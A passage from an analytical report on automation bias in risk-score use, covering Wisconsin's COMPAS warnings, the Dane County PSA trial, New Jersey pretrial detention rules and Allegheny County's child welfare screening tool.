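In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that an appeal court would struggle to check. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, also writing separately, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would have made them address the information in the warning. She also criticised the court for refusing a brief from Northpointe when the justices did not understand how COMPAS worked.

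### Experiments with Wisconsin's warning

In an experiment published in 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo tested one of the five cautions, the one about minority offenders. They paid 225 US workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk to read 40 profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict who would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profiles, a third also saw COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with the caution below them. Workers earned a bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

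| Source of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Workers who saw profiles only | 54.2% |
| Workers who also saw the scores | 51.0% |
| Workers who saw the scores and the caution | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

Adding the caution raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants how they had used the scores, nobody mentioned the caution. The experiment did not directly measure whether the caution made people follow the scores less. Online workers predicting crime are also a poor substitute for judges sentencing defendants.

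Their second experiment shows that a score can change people's estimates a good deal without making their predictions more accurate, so measuring only accuracy can miss the score's influence. They lowered the COMPAS score by 3 points for one group of participants and raised it by 3 for another, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. The first group rated the 40 defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 5.96. The researchers calculated that participants moved, on average, 57% of the way between the two scores.

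Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings more fully in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They gave 50 past cases with known outcomes to 878 Americans who had served on juries. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. The warnings also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

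Plainer language made essentially no difference, nor did information about how inaccurate machine predictions are. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when participants saw the prediction before making a decision of their own.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried stronger measures. Payment for correct answers and feedback on accuracy had a small and statistically uncertain effect. Adding strong graphical warnings made participants less likely to follow the advice. But the warnings did harm, because participants rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

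The results may be weak partly because there was little deference to reduce. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), had already tested machine advice without warnings. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. A warning cannot reduce such a small effect by much. It might do more where people follow a score closely, although jurors' reactions in a bail experiment are uncertain evidence about judges at sentencing.

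### Why a general warning can make decisions worse

Like a weight duty, a warning attached to every score does not help the judge tell right scores from wrong ones. Official B from the earlier example followed 90% of right scores and 90% of wrong ones. If a warning reduced both figures to 80%, the official would follow fewer wrong scores but also fewer right ones.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
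|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed (of 70) | 63 | 56 |
| Wrong scores followed (of 30) | 27 | 24 |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 80% |
| Correct decisions, if the choice is yes or no | 66 | 62 |

The over-reliance rate falls by ten percentage points, but Official B makes four more mistakes because the warning prevents three wrong decisions and causes seven. For yes-or-no decisions, a warning that reduces trust in every score equally helps only if the scores are wrong more than half the time. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's result with graphical warnings is worse still, because participants lost more trust in the better advice.

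Wisconsin's five cautions are the same for every defendant. A warning would be more useful if it identified doubtful scores, for example by noting that the record contains a disputed arrest or that the defendant belongs to a group whose risk the tool overestimates by a known amount.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Even a good score is partly arbitrary, because two equally defensible models can rate the same person differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee and colleagues ran a college admissions experiment to test whether this kind of uncertainty affects experts' decisions. Admissions officers saw a single score, with no warning or margin of error, and did not know which of two models had produced it.

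Both models used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method, to predict admission from the university's past decisions. One was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate, but their scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

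Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment is therefore good evidence against mechanical deference to the scores, but weaker evidence that they had no influence.

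Vaccaro and Waldo's participants were much easier to sway, but they were estimating risk from only a short profile, while the admissions officers had essays and recommendation letters and made real decisions. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention and set no cut-off for admission. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or gave it some weight but discounted small differences, but in either case the officers resisted arbitrary variation without a warning.

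### The Dane County trial

The trial in Dane County tested a different tool at an earlier stage of a criminal case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) describes how a judge received a recommendation and risk scores from the points-based PSA in randomly selected cases.

At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. The judge could also impose conditions such as monitoring or drug testing. As in Kentucky, cash bail did not necessarily mean jail. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part. This judge saw the PSA in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones.

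Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. The trial covered 1,891 cases, or about 945 in each group, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of them. With those numbers, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. The trial should therefore have detected a change as large as the 15-point one that followed Kentucky's reform, but could have missed a change of two or three points.

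The judge followed the recommendation in 70% of the cases that came with one, but the control group shows that this rate is possible even if the PSA had no influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the judge's unaided decisions in that group with the recommendations that the judge had not seen. In 54.1% of the cases, both the decision and the recommendation were for a signature bond. In another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond and the recommendation was cash bail. The judge required cash bail in the remaining quarter. Depending on how many of those decisions matched the PSA, the unaided agreement rate was between 54% and 79%.

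### Did the PSA improve decisions?

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA. One kind of mistake is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other, which researchers cannot count directly, is requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime on a signature bond.

Randomisation still lets researchers compare the two groups. Suppose that 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Researchers do not know this number, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these people without the PSA and to 63 with it, the PSA has prevented three unnecessary demands for cash. The difference is three whether the true total is 70 or 80.

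These figures are invented. In the actual trial, showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change how often either kind of mistake occurred, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this held across sex and race.

Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because no group of defendants had their bail set by the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method can still make this comparison, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA made more errors overall than the unaided judge and recommended cash bail for more people who did not need it. This suggests that following every recommendation would have made decisions worse. The result concerns one judge and one version of a recommendation, so it does not show that judges in general are better than algorithms.

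### How the trial's design could have affected the judge

A standard trial assumes that showing the judge a score in one case does not affect decisions in other cases. Raji and Liu doubt this assumption when the same judge decides cases in both groups. A judge who sees the PSA in only half of their cases might ignore it to treat everyone consistently, but follow it more if it came with every case. The trial would then underestimate the effect of introducing the PSA everywhere.

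In the simplest version of their model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected is

responsiveness = baseline + *a* × share of earlier cases with a score

where *a* measures how much regular exposure matters. Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. With scores in half of all cases, responsiveness is 0.4, and with scores in every case it is 0.6. If the recommendations would raise the use of cash bail by 10 percentage points when followed fully, the trial would find an effect of 4 points, but adopting the tool everywhere would have an effect of 6 points.

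Raji and Liu also model two ways exposure could make judges less responsive. Judges may stop acting on high-risk warnings if they see too many, or lose trust in the tool if they see it make mistakes. If high-risk warnings cause fatigue, a trial that shows the score in half of all cases could overestimate the effect of full adoption. The criticism therefore does not show that the PSA has a larger effect than the trial found.

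Imai and colleagues tested whether one case influenced another and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test rearranged the order of cases but kept the share of cases with a score the same. If judges respond to that share, the test would miss the effect. Raji and Liu recommend giving some judges a score in every case and others no scores, which would require a trial with many judges.

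To see how much the design could matter, Raji and Liu reused the Dane County data to simulate several judges with different levels of exposure. The estimated effect on decisions changed by up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges respond to exposure because the model assumes they do. The simulations therefore show how far off the trial's estimate could be if the model is right, but provide no new evidence about how real judges behave.

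The concern about exposure applies less to the admissions experiment, because officers saw a score for every applicant. The experiment still found little effect, but it compared one score with another rather than with no score.

### Is automation bias widespread in courts?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review of research that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cover studies published mainly between 2010 and 2025, mostly from the United States. They found the studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, so they may have missed some relevant work.

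Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found that the use of risk tools was associated with substantially lower incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that ratio would reduce the share to 39%. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reasonably give more weight to the null result from Dane County, but that trial had only one judge.

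This evidence counts against the claim that judges routinely defer to risk scores. If they did, the Dane County judge should have required cash bail noticeably more often when the PSA was available, because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions. Frequent overrides in other courts are also evidence against the claim.

A small average effect does not show that automation bias is rare, because it could combine some judges who follow wrong scores with others who react against right ones. Few court studies can measure over-reliance itself. There is also little evidence on scores that carry heavy legal weight, or on judges who have used the same tool for many years. In Virginia, at least, judges' use of the scores declined over time.

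Whether a warning like Wisconsin's helps a court depends partly on whether its judges more often follow bad scores or reject good ones. If they already reject many good scores, encouraging them to distrust every score could make their decisions worse.

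## New Jersey detention hearings: the legal weight of a recommendation

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to limit a score's influence with a warning. New Jersey has instead twice changed the legal weight of a recommendation. From January 2017, judges could treat a recommendation against release as enough evidence to jail a defendant until trial. The state Supreme Court withdrew that rule in May 2018, but judges still had to consider the recommendation. In June 2022, the legislature brought the rule back for certain gun charges.

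### How a charge can outweigh a score

Before 2017, New Jersey relied on money bail. In 2012, nearly 12% of the people in its county jails were there because they could not post $2,500 or less, according to New Jersey Courts' *Report of the Reconvened Joint Committee on Criminal Justice* (2023). The Criminal Justice Reform Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, largely replaced money bail with supervised release for most defendants and detention without bail for some.

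New Jersey uses the PSA, the points-based tool described earlier, at two stages. According to the research organisation MDRC, police see a version of it when deciding whether to send someone home with a court date or seek a warrant, which means jail. For those in jail, court staff prepare an assessment for a judge. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022) requires the judge to decide on release within 48 hours.

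New Jersey's "Decision Making Framework" turns the PSA's 1-to-6 scores for missing court and new criminal activity, along with a flag for a raised risk of violence, into a recommendation. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2022), a directive from the head of the courts' administration, sets out the framework's twelve steps. Some steps lead to a recommendation against release because of the assessment, for example when either score is 6. Others do so because of the charge alone, such as first-degree robbery, carjacking or sexual assault.

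If none of these steps applies, a grid converts the two scores into a level of monitoring, which the charge can raise. Suppose the grid gives level 2, which requires one phone call and one meeting a month. A charge under the No Early Release Act, which covers the most serious crimes, raises this to level 3, which requires a call and a meeting every other week. If the defendant is also charged with certain weapons offences, the level can rise again, to home detention.

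The difference between a score and a charge matters because the score sorts people by risk. For its report on 2022 to 2024, New Jersey Courts followed released defendants until their cases ended or the study period closed. Depending on the year, 11% to 13% of those with a new-crime score of 1 faced a new charge, compared with 58% to 66% of those with a score of 6. A robbery charge leads to the same recommendation for both groups. This policy choice may be defensible, because another robbery would do more harm than most new offences.

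### What the law asked of judges

The act presumes release for all charges except murder and crimes that carry a possible life sentence. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no release conditions would reasonably ensure that the defendant comes to court, endangers nobody and does not obstruct the case. Judge Sabatino (2017), in *State of New Jersey v. C.W*, places it between the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim need only be more likely than not, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The evidence should leave the judge with "a firm belief or conviction".

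In 2017, three provisions governed what a judge did with the recommendation:

- The act said that judges "shall consider" the risk assessment and the recommendation before deciding on release.
- Under N.J.S.A. 2A:162-23(a)(2), a judge who departed from the recommendation had to explain why in the document authorising release.
- Court Rule 3:4A(b)(5) let judges treat "release not recommended" as prima facie evidence, sufficient to overcome the presumption of release.

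The second provision, like the UK immigration software discussed later, requires more explanation for rejecting a recommendation than for following it. Judges who detain someone also give reasons, but they can cite the recommendation as one of them, whereas judges who release someone against the recommendation must explain why they didn't follow it. A judge who fears blame, as in the explanation of deference in Kentucky, may find detention safer.

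The prima facie rule began as a substitute for a change in the law. A committee that drafted rules for the new system wanted the legislature to presume detention for more crimes. The committee noted in its 2016 report, published by New Jersey Courts, that the framework already advised against release for most of these crimes. The committee's majority hoped to avoid lengthy hearings, as Chief Justice Rabner (2018) recounts in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*. The committee could not rewrite the statute through a court rule, so it proposed the prima facie rule, over objections from the Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

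### C.W.: low scores and a recommendation to detain

In January 2017, police arrested C.W., a 20-year-old accused of asking an 11-year-old girl who lived nearby to touch him sexually. Prosecutors charged him with attempted sexual assault and endangering a child. His PSA scores were 1 for risk of missing court and 2 for risk of new criminal activity, with no violence flag. The report to the judge nonetheless said "Release Not Recommended" and listed conditions to impose if the judge released him anyway.

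The report did not explain the recommendation. Defence lawyers and the ACLU argued that the charge had produced it automatically, but the appeal court lacked the information to decide. The New Jersey Attorney General's *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* supports their account, because it lists sexual assault among the charges that automatically led to a recommendation against release.

C.W.'s scores were also a poor guide to his risk. The PSA does not count juvenile records, and a juvenile court had found him responsible for an earlier attempted sexual assault, then confined him for three years after two probation violations. While confined, he had little opportunity to miss court dates or build up an adult record. The recommendation was more cautious than the scores, but apparently for reasons unrelated to his juvenile record or confinement.

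The trial judge found that prosecutors had not met their burden and released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring. The judge did not explain the departure from the recommendation, as the statute required, so the appeal court ordered written reasons. In a statement two days later, the judge summarised the arguments and mentioned the low scores again, but still did not address the recommendation.

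Sabatino suspected that the form was partly to blame. The judge may have read "release not recommended" and the conditions that followed as two equal options, and so believed that home detention complied with the recommendation. The courts dropped the second half of the form in March 2017. It is also unclear whether to count the judge's decision as agreement with the tool, because it fitted the scores, contradicted the first half of the recommendation and broadly matched the second.

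The appeal court held that appeal judges should uphold a detention or release decision unless the trial judge abused their discretion, but should decide legal questions afresh. Legal errors include ignoring a factor that the law requires judges to consider and failing to give adequate reasons. Appeal judges therefore defer less to a departure from the recommendation if the trial judge did not explain it. The act partly offsets this pressure to follow the recommendation by giving defendants a right to appeal against detention, while prosecutors need permission to appeal against release.

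The court also held that a recommendation against release does not create a presumption that the defendant must rebut. A judge may rely on it as prima facie evidence but may also demand more from the prosecutor. A judge who rejects a recommendation must explain why in writing, even if the recommendation was automatic. The court sent the case back for reconsideration and left C.W.'s release conditions in place in the meantime.

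### Travis: one charge counted several times

Hassan Travis had the lowest possible scores, 1 and 1, and no convictions. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree robbery after a victim said Travis had robbed and shot at him. The charge led to a recommendation against release, and the judge detained him.

The judge listed six considerations: the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, Travis's background, the prima facie case that the recommendation created, his motive to flee from serious charges, and the danger shown by the violence of the offence. Four of the six came from the alleged crime. The recommendation only repeated the charge, much as Loomis's COMPAS score partly repeated his record, although it looked like separate evidence.

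The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the prima facie rule in May 2018, although Travis had by then pleaded guilty to a lesser robbery charge. It held that a recommendation based only on the charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for crimes where the act presumes detention. Otherwise, judges could detain someone just for being accused of a crime for which the legislature presumed release.

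The court deleted the prima facie wording for every recommendation. Prosecutors had asked to keep it for recommendations based on high scores, but the court thought a mixed rule would cause mistakes. Judges must still consider a recommendation and, as Rabner put it, "may rely heavily on it". He thought the deleted wording "accomplishes little in practice", because prosecutors routinely brought other evidence. But it had played some part in Travis's case, where the first appeal court to review the detention noted that the recommendation overcame the presumption of release.

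Justice Barry Albin agreed with the ruling, which reduced the recommendation's weight, but pointed to a "lingering effect". The framework still recommended detention for crimes where the law presumes release, and judges who released those defendants still had the extra work of explaining why.

### Mercedes: an override that caught a mistake

In the companion case, Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a shooting and, separately, over heroin that police found in a car he was driving. His assessment for the shooting gave him a 4 for missing court and a 4 for new crime. His assessment for the drug charges gave him a 5 and a 6, because it also counted the shooting as a "pending charge".

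That was wrong because, under the PSA's definitions, a charge generally counts as pending only if the defendant was already on pretrial release when the new offence occurred. Police had arrested Mercedes for the shooting and the drugs on the same day. One complaint gave the wrong arrest date, which may have caused the error. The trial judge did not have the definition in front of him, but he saw that Mercedes had never been arrested and released on the earlier charge, so he refused to rely on the score. The Supreme Court agreed that he had corrected a mistake.

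Although the judge caught an error in the score, he made mistakes of his own. He treated two drug convictions as one, gave little weight to nine missed hearings, and discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant that the defence had not raised. The Supreme Court could not tell how these points had affected the decision to release Mercedes, so it returned the case to him. But because he had explained much of his reasoning, the court could separate the good override from the doubtful judgments around it, which the appeal court in C.W.'s case could not do.

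### Reopening old orders

After the ruling, detained defendants could ask for a new hearing only if the judge had relied solely on the recommendation, the recommendation was based solely on the charge, and the charge was not one for which the act presumes detention. Under *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2018), an earlier directive on the procedure, an order giving several reasons did not qualify.

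Travis's order, which listed six considerations, would have failed this test. A list of reasons shows that the judge had other grounds for detention, but not that those grounds would have been enough without the recommendation. Fuller orders were thus harder to reopen, however much the recommendation had influenced the judge.

### The return of prima facie weight

The 2018 ruling rested on the wording of the act, so the legislature could pass a law letting recommendations serve as prima facie evidence again. A June 2022 law requires a recommendation against release for many gun charges that carry mandatory prison terms under the state's Graves Act, though not for ordinary unlawful possession of a handgun. If the judge finds probable cause that the defendant committed the crime, that recommendation may serve as prima facie evidence. Grant told judges that they could give it "greater weight",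 but that the law created no presumption of detention and prosecutors still had to meet the usual standard of proof.

Leaving aside crimes where the act presumes detention, the changes look like this:

| Period | Recommendations covered | What a recommendation against release can do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to April 2018 | All | Overcome the presumption of release by itself, if the judge accepts it |
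| Since May 2018 | All, except for the listed gun charges since 2022 | Count heavily among other factors; one based only on the charge cannot justify detention alone |
| Since June 2022 | Those for the listed gun charges | Overcome the presumption by itself, if the judge finds probable cause and accepts it |

The difference is clearest when a prosecutor offers a charge-based recommendation and little else. If the judge must only consider the recommendation, the prosecutor should lose for lack of evidence about this defendant, whereas if it has prima facie weight, the prosecutor can win. The stronger rule matters less to a judge who already has a firm view, because neither rule compels detention. It mainly allows an undecided judge to rely on the recommendation without seeking more evidence, which is risky when the recommendation is wrong.

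Early figures suggest that the 2022 law had a small effect. New Jersey Courts found that prosecutors sought detention for 85.6% of defendants covered by the law and that judges ordered it at a rate of 66.8%, both slightly higher than before. Since all these defendants had a recommendation against release, the second figure is roughly the rate at which judges agreed with the recommendation. Judges rejected about a third of the recommendations despite their extra weight. Detention was also becoming more common in other cases at the time, so the law may not have caused the rise.

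The same report proposed giving prima facie weight to recommendations to revoke the release of people arrested again while two earlier arrests were still pending. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, describes a bill that would apply the idea to detention hearings. This idea has better statistical support than giving weight based on a charge alone. Among people released in 2021, 57% of those with two or more pending arrests were arrested again, compared with 20% of those with no pending charges. But 43% of the first group were not arrested again during the study period, and prima facie weight would not help a judge identify them.

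### How often judges follow recommendations

There appears to be no published statewide figure for how often New Jersey judges follow recommendations overall. The courts publish the results of prosecutors' detention motions, but these are a rough substitute because prosecutors can seek detention without a recommendation against release and don't always seek it when there is one.

| Year | Motions decided | Detention ordered | Share |
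|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13,441 | 7,974 | 59.3% |
| 2018 | 16,809 | 8,797 | 52.3% |
| 2019 | 15,033 | 7,456 | 49.6% |
| 2020 | 12,651 | 6,604 | 52.2% |
| 2021 | 12,826 | 6,817 | 53.1% |
| 2022 | 12,301 | 6,966 | 56.6% |

The share of detention motions granted fell by seven percentage points in 2018, the year the court withdrew the prima facie rule. The drop may mean that the rule had encouraged detention, but judges also decided 25% more motions that year, so prosecutors may have been bringing weaker cases. The share then rose by seven points between 2019 and 2022, although the gun law applied only to some cases in the last six months of that period. In the first half of 2025 it was 61.6%, according to preliminary figures from New Jersey Courts, which is higher than when every recommendation against release could carry prima facie weight.

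Differences between counties are much larger than these changes over time. In 2022, judges granted 28% of the motions they decided in Ocean County and 66% in Passaic County, under the same statute and framework. Some of the gap must reflect which cases prosecutors chose to bring. Even so, the legal weight of the recommendation seems unlikely to be the main influence on the results.

Police also depart from the tool's recommendations. Of 7,258 people released in 2021 despite having two or more pending arrests, 67% had received a summons although the framework would have recommended a warrant. The 67% figure overstates how often officers departed from the framework, because it leaves out people whom police arrested on a warrant and judges then detained.

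### The phrase "significant weight"

No statute or ruling now in force appears to require judges to give a risk score "significant weight" or "great weight". California came close in 2018, when a committee of the state's judicial council drafted a rule for a new law abolishing cash bail. Under the draft in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Procedure* (2018), courts "must give significant weight to the risk assessment score". It also required them to consider the tool's limitations and, to prevent double counting, avoid placing undue emphasis on facts already included in the score. A referendum petition suspended the law before it took effect (note in California Penal Code, 2018), and voters rejected the law in 2020.

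Civil rights groups had objected to the wording. In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Koepke pointed out that "significant" can mean anything from noticeable to very important, and that the draft also called the score "not determinative", so courts could use the score however they liked. The groups recommended New Jersey's 2018 ruling as a better model because it at least barred judges from detaining a person solely because of a charge-based recommendation.

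The closest phrase in a ruling comes from C.W.'s case, where the appeal court said that "in appropriate cases" judges should give "considerable weight" to a sex offender's tier under Megan's Law, the state's registration system. The tier comes from a different points-based scale, not the PSA. That scale scores 13 criteria, multiplies the scores by set weights and sorts people into low, moderate or high risk. C.W. was in the highest tier, but another panel had already sent part of that classification back for reconsideration, and neither side had told the trial judge.

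## Allegheny County child welfare: overriding wrong scores

The New Jersey judge who refused to rely on Jonathan Mercedes's score caught one error, but a single case cannot show how often people notice such errors. Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose child welfare hotline began using a risk score in August 2016. A software fault gave staff thousands of wrong scores before the county fixed it. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

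### How the score reaches a call screener

Hotline call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They can "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen out" the report, which closes it without an investigation. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse, and leaves most others to the county's discretion. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is meant to help with these discretionary decisions. The county's Department of Human Services describes the tool as still in use on its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

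According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the screener runs the score only after checking the caller's account against official records, identifying everyone in the household, and entering details of the risk, the child's safety and the allegations. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score. This order partly resembles a sequencing requirement, although the county does not mention any decision being recorded before the score appears.

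In the original version, one model estimated the chance that a child would be placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance that the child would be reported to the hotline again. Each model sorted children by predicted risk into 20 groups of equal size, so a score of 20 meant that a child was in the top 5% of predicted risk, not that the child had a fixed probability of either outcome. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

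The county later dropped the second model, because a family can be reported many times without serious abuse. The newer version uses LASSO, a form of regression that selects the most useful predictors from a long list. LASSO is a simple kind of machine learning, but its scores are much harder to check by hand than the PSA's, which are based on nine facts.

A placement score of 18 or more added a "mandatory screen-in" flag to a report. Only the placement score counted, so a 19 from the other model did not trigger the flag. Despite the flag's name, a screener could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes investigation as the default for flagged reports, not an obligation. Staff screened in 61% of flagged reports for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018.

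### How researchers knew which scores were wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied decisions from before the tool's launch to December 2017. Some scores were wrong because some of the live database queries that supplied the model with facts about each family wrongly returned zero. For example, a query might have found no earlier reports about a family that had four, which would usually have lowered the score.

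The correct records still existed, so the researchers could rerun the model and compare the result with the score the screener saw. Some differences had a more ordinary cause, such as a change after the call in who was suspected. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the recalculated score, though even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a child's risk.

In a 2022 follow-up with almost the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined 10,946 reports made after the launch. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%. Most of the errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags.

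| | Flag appeared | No flag appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The approval rule therefore did not operate in 1,958 (69%) of the reports it was meant to cover, so screeners could close them without asking anyone.

### How often staff followed the wrong scores

Staff did pay attention to the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the overall share of reports investigated stayed at around 45% after the launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among children who should have had a flag. Investigations of low- and moderate-risk cases became less common.

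Staff considered more than the displayed scores, though. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated cases with the same score at the same rate, whether the score was right or wrong. They also investigated around 30% of cases with the lowest displayed scores.

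The investigators' findings suggest that these overrides were sensible. Among investigations in the same range of scores, more than half of those with a score that was too low led the county to open a case for services, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

The evidence on wrong flags is much weaker. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those with a wrong flag. The second figure roughly measures over-reliance, but some of these families probably needed a visit for reasons the score did not capture. The difference also rests on very few decisions. The follow-up had only 41 wrongly flagged reports, and with that few, chance could move a rate of 57% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The 2020 study counted children instead of reports, but siblings in the same report share one decision,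 so counting them separately adds little information.

The errors were also not random. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from facts about the case, so wrongly scored families may have differed from others in ways that mattered to staff. Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the displayed score had been too low, and the odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were nearly three times as high. These families seem to have been at greater risk than even the correct score indicated. Staff may have responded to dangers that neither score captured, without suspecting a fault in the tool.

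### What staff knew apart from the score

Screeners had heard the caller's account and could search the county's records themselves. The fault affected the figures that went into the score, but not the records on the screener's computer. A screener who opened the file of the family with four earlier reports would have seen all four.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners' experience probably helped too. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation listing "no earlier reports" might have exposed the fault, but busy staff might also have taken it as a reason not to open the file.

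The results are evidence against the idea that staff who use a score stop looking for other evidence, at least in a tool's first year and a half. They don't show that any one feature of the process protected staff, because the researchers could not vary those features. For instance, nobody knows how screeners would have done without access to the records.

### Why the approval rule may have caused errors

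The follow-up reported a slight tendency towards automation bias when the flag appeared. After adjustment for the recalculated score, the type of allegation and other factors, a wrong flag was associated with roughly double the odds of an investigation. The plausible range ran from no effect to a fourfold increase, so the result was not statistically significant. When staff did investigate wrongly flagged reports, the odds of finding a need for services were about a quarter of those in similar cases. That result also missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

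Scores that were too high but did not lead to a wrong flag had a much smaller effect, and the resulting investigations were no less likely to uncover a need for services. The approval rule is a plausible cause of this difference. However, flagged reports also had a very high score and the word "mandatory" on the screen, and 41 cases are too few to separate the effects of the rule, the score and the label.

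Requiring approval for only one option makes that option less attractive. For example, a screener might think there is a 15% chance that a child is in danger, and might count overlooking the danger as a loss of 10 units and an unnecessary investigation as a loss of 2. Closing the report then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, and investigating has an expected loss of 0.85 × 2, or 1.7, so the screener prefers to close it. If finding a supervisor and defending the decision add 0.4 to the expected loss from closing, it rises to 1.9 and the screener investigates.

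The screener's estimate of the risk has not changed, but with these invented numbers, the rule lowers the risk at which the screener investigates from 16.7% to 13.3%, whether the flag is right or wrong. Requiring written reasons only for rejecting a recommendation has the same weakness.

Some screeners said in interviews that they felt pushed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree. Allegheny County DHS cites these interviews from *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues. The pressure had limits, since staff still closed about a third of flagged cases.

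The county may want this tilt, because overlooking serious abuse is worse than making an unnecessary visit. But unnecessary investigations intrude on families and take staff time. The county can investigate only so many reports, and after the launch it investigated 49% of those that did not warrant a flag, down from 61%.

The approval rule gives supervisors a chance to stop a screener from wrongly closing a flagged report, but it provides no check on a screener who accepts a wrong flag. It also doesn't help when a fault makes the score too low and the flag never appears. Supervisors could check for these mistakes by also reviewing a random sample of decisions that followed the tool.

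The county has since extended its defaults. Screeners now see "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. They see "low-risk protocol" when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. The software preselects investigation for the first group and closure for the second, and supervisors can override either choice. The low-risk default could encourage staff to close a report that describes real danger because the family has little history.

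Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) found that investigations of high-risk-protocol cases rose substantially with the LASSO version and its accompanying policies. Yet the share of investigated children whose families the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. This could mean the new default led to more unnecessary investigations. But the share also fell among cases that the law requires the county to investigate, so other policy changes probably explain at least part of the drop.

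### How caseworkers in Colorado talked about scores

In the Allegheny studies, researchers infer what staff were thinking from their decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines what caseworkers said to each other, using transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Officials there recorded the meetings soon after introducing a similar tool. The recordings covered 207 reports, and teams could see a score for a randomly chosen subset.

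The Douglas County tool used LASSO regression on 460 facts to predict placement outside the home within two years. It drew on past records and excluded the allegation the team was discussing. Teams read the family's history, then the new report, and discussed what to do. They were supposed to open the score only after reaching an initial assessment, then consider it in their final decision. This is close to a full sequencing requirement, except that a group made the first judgment.

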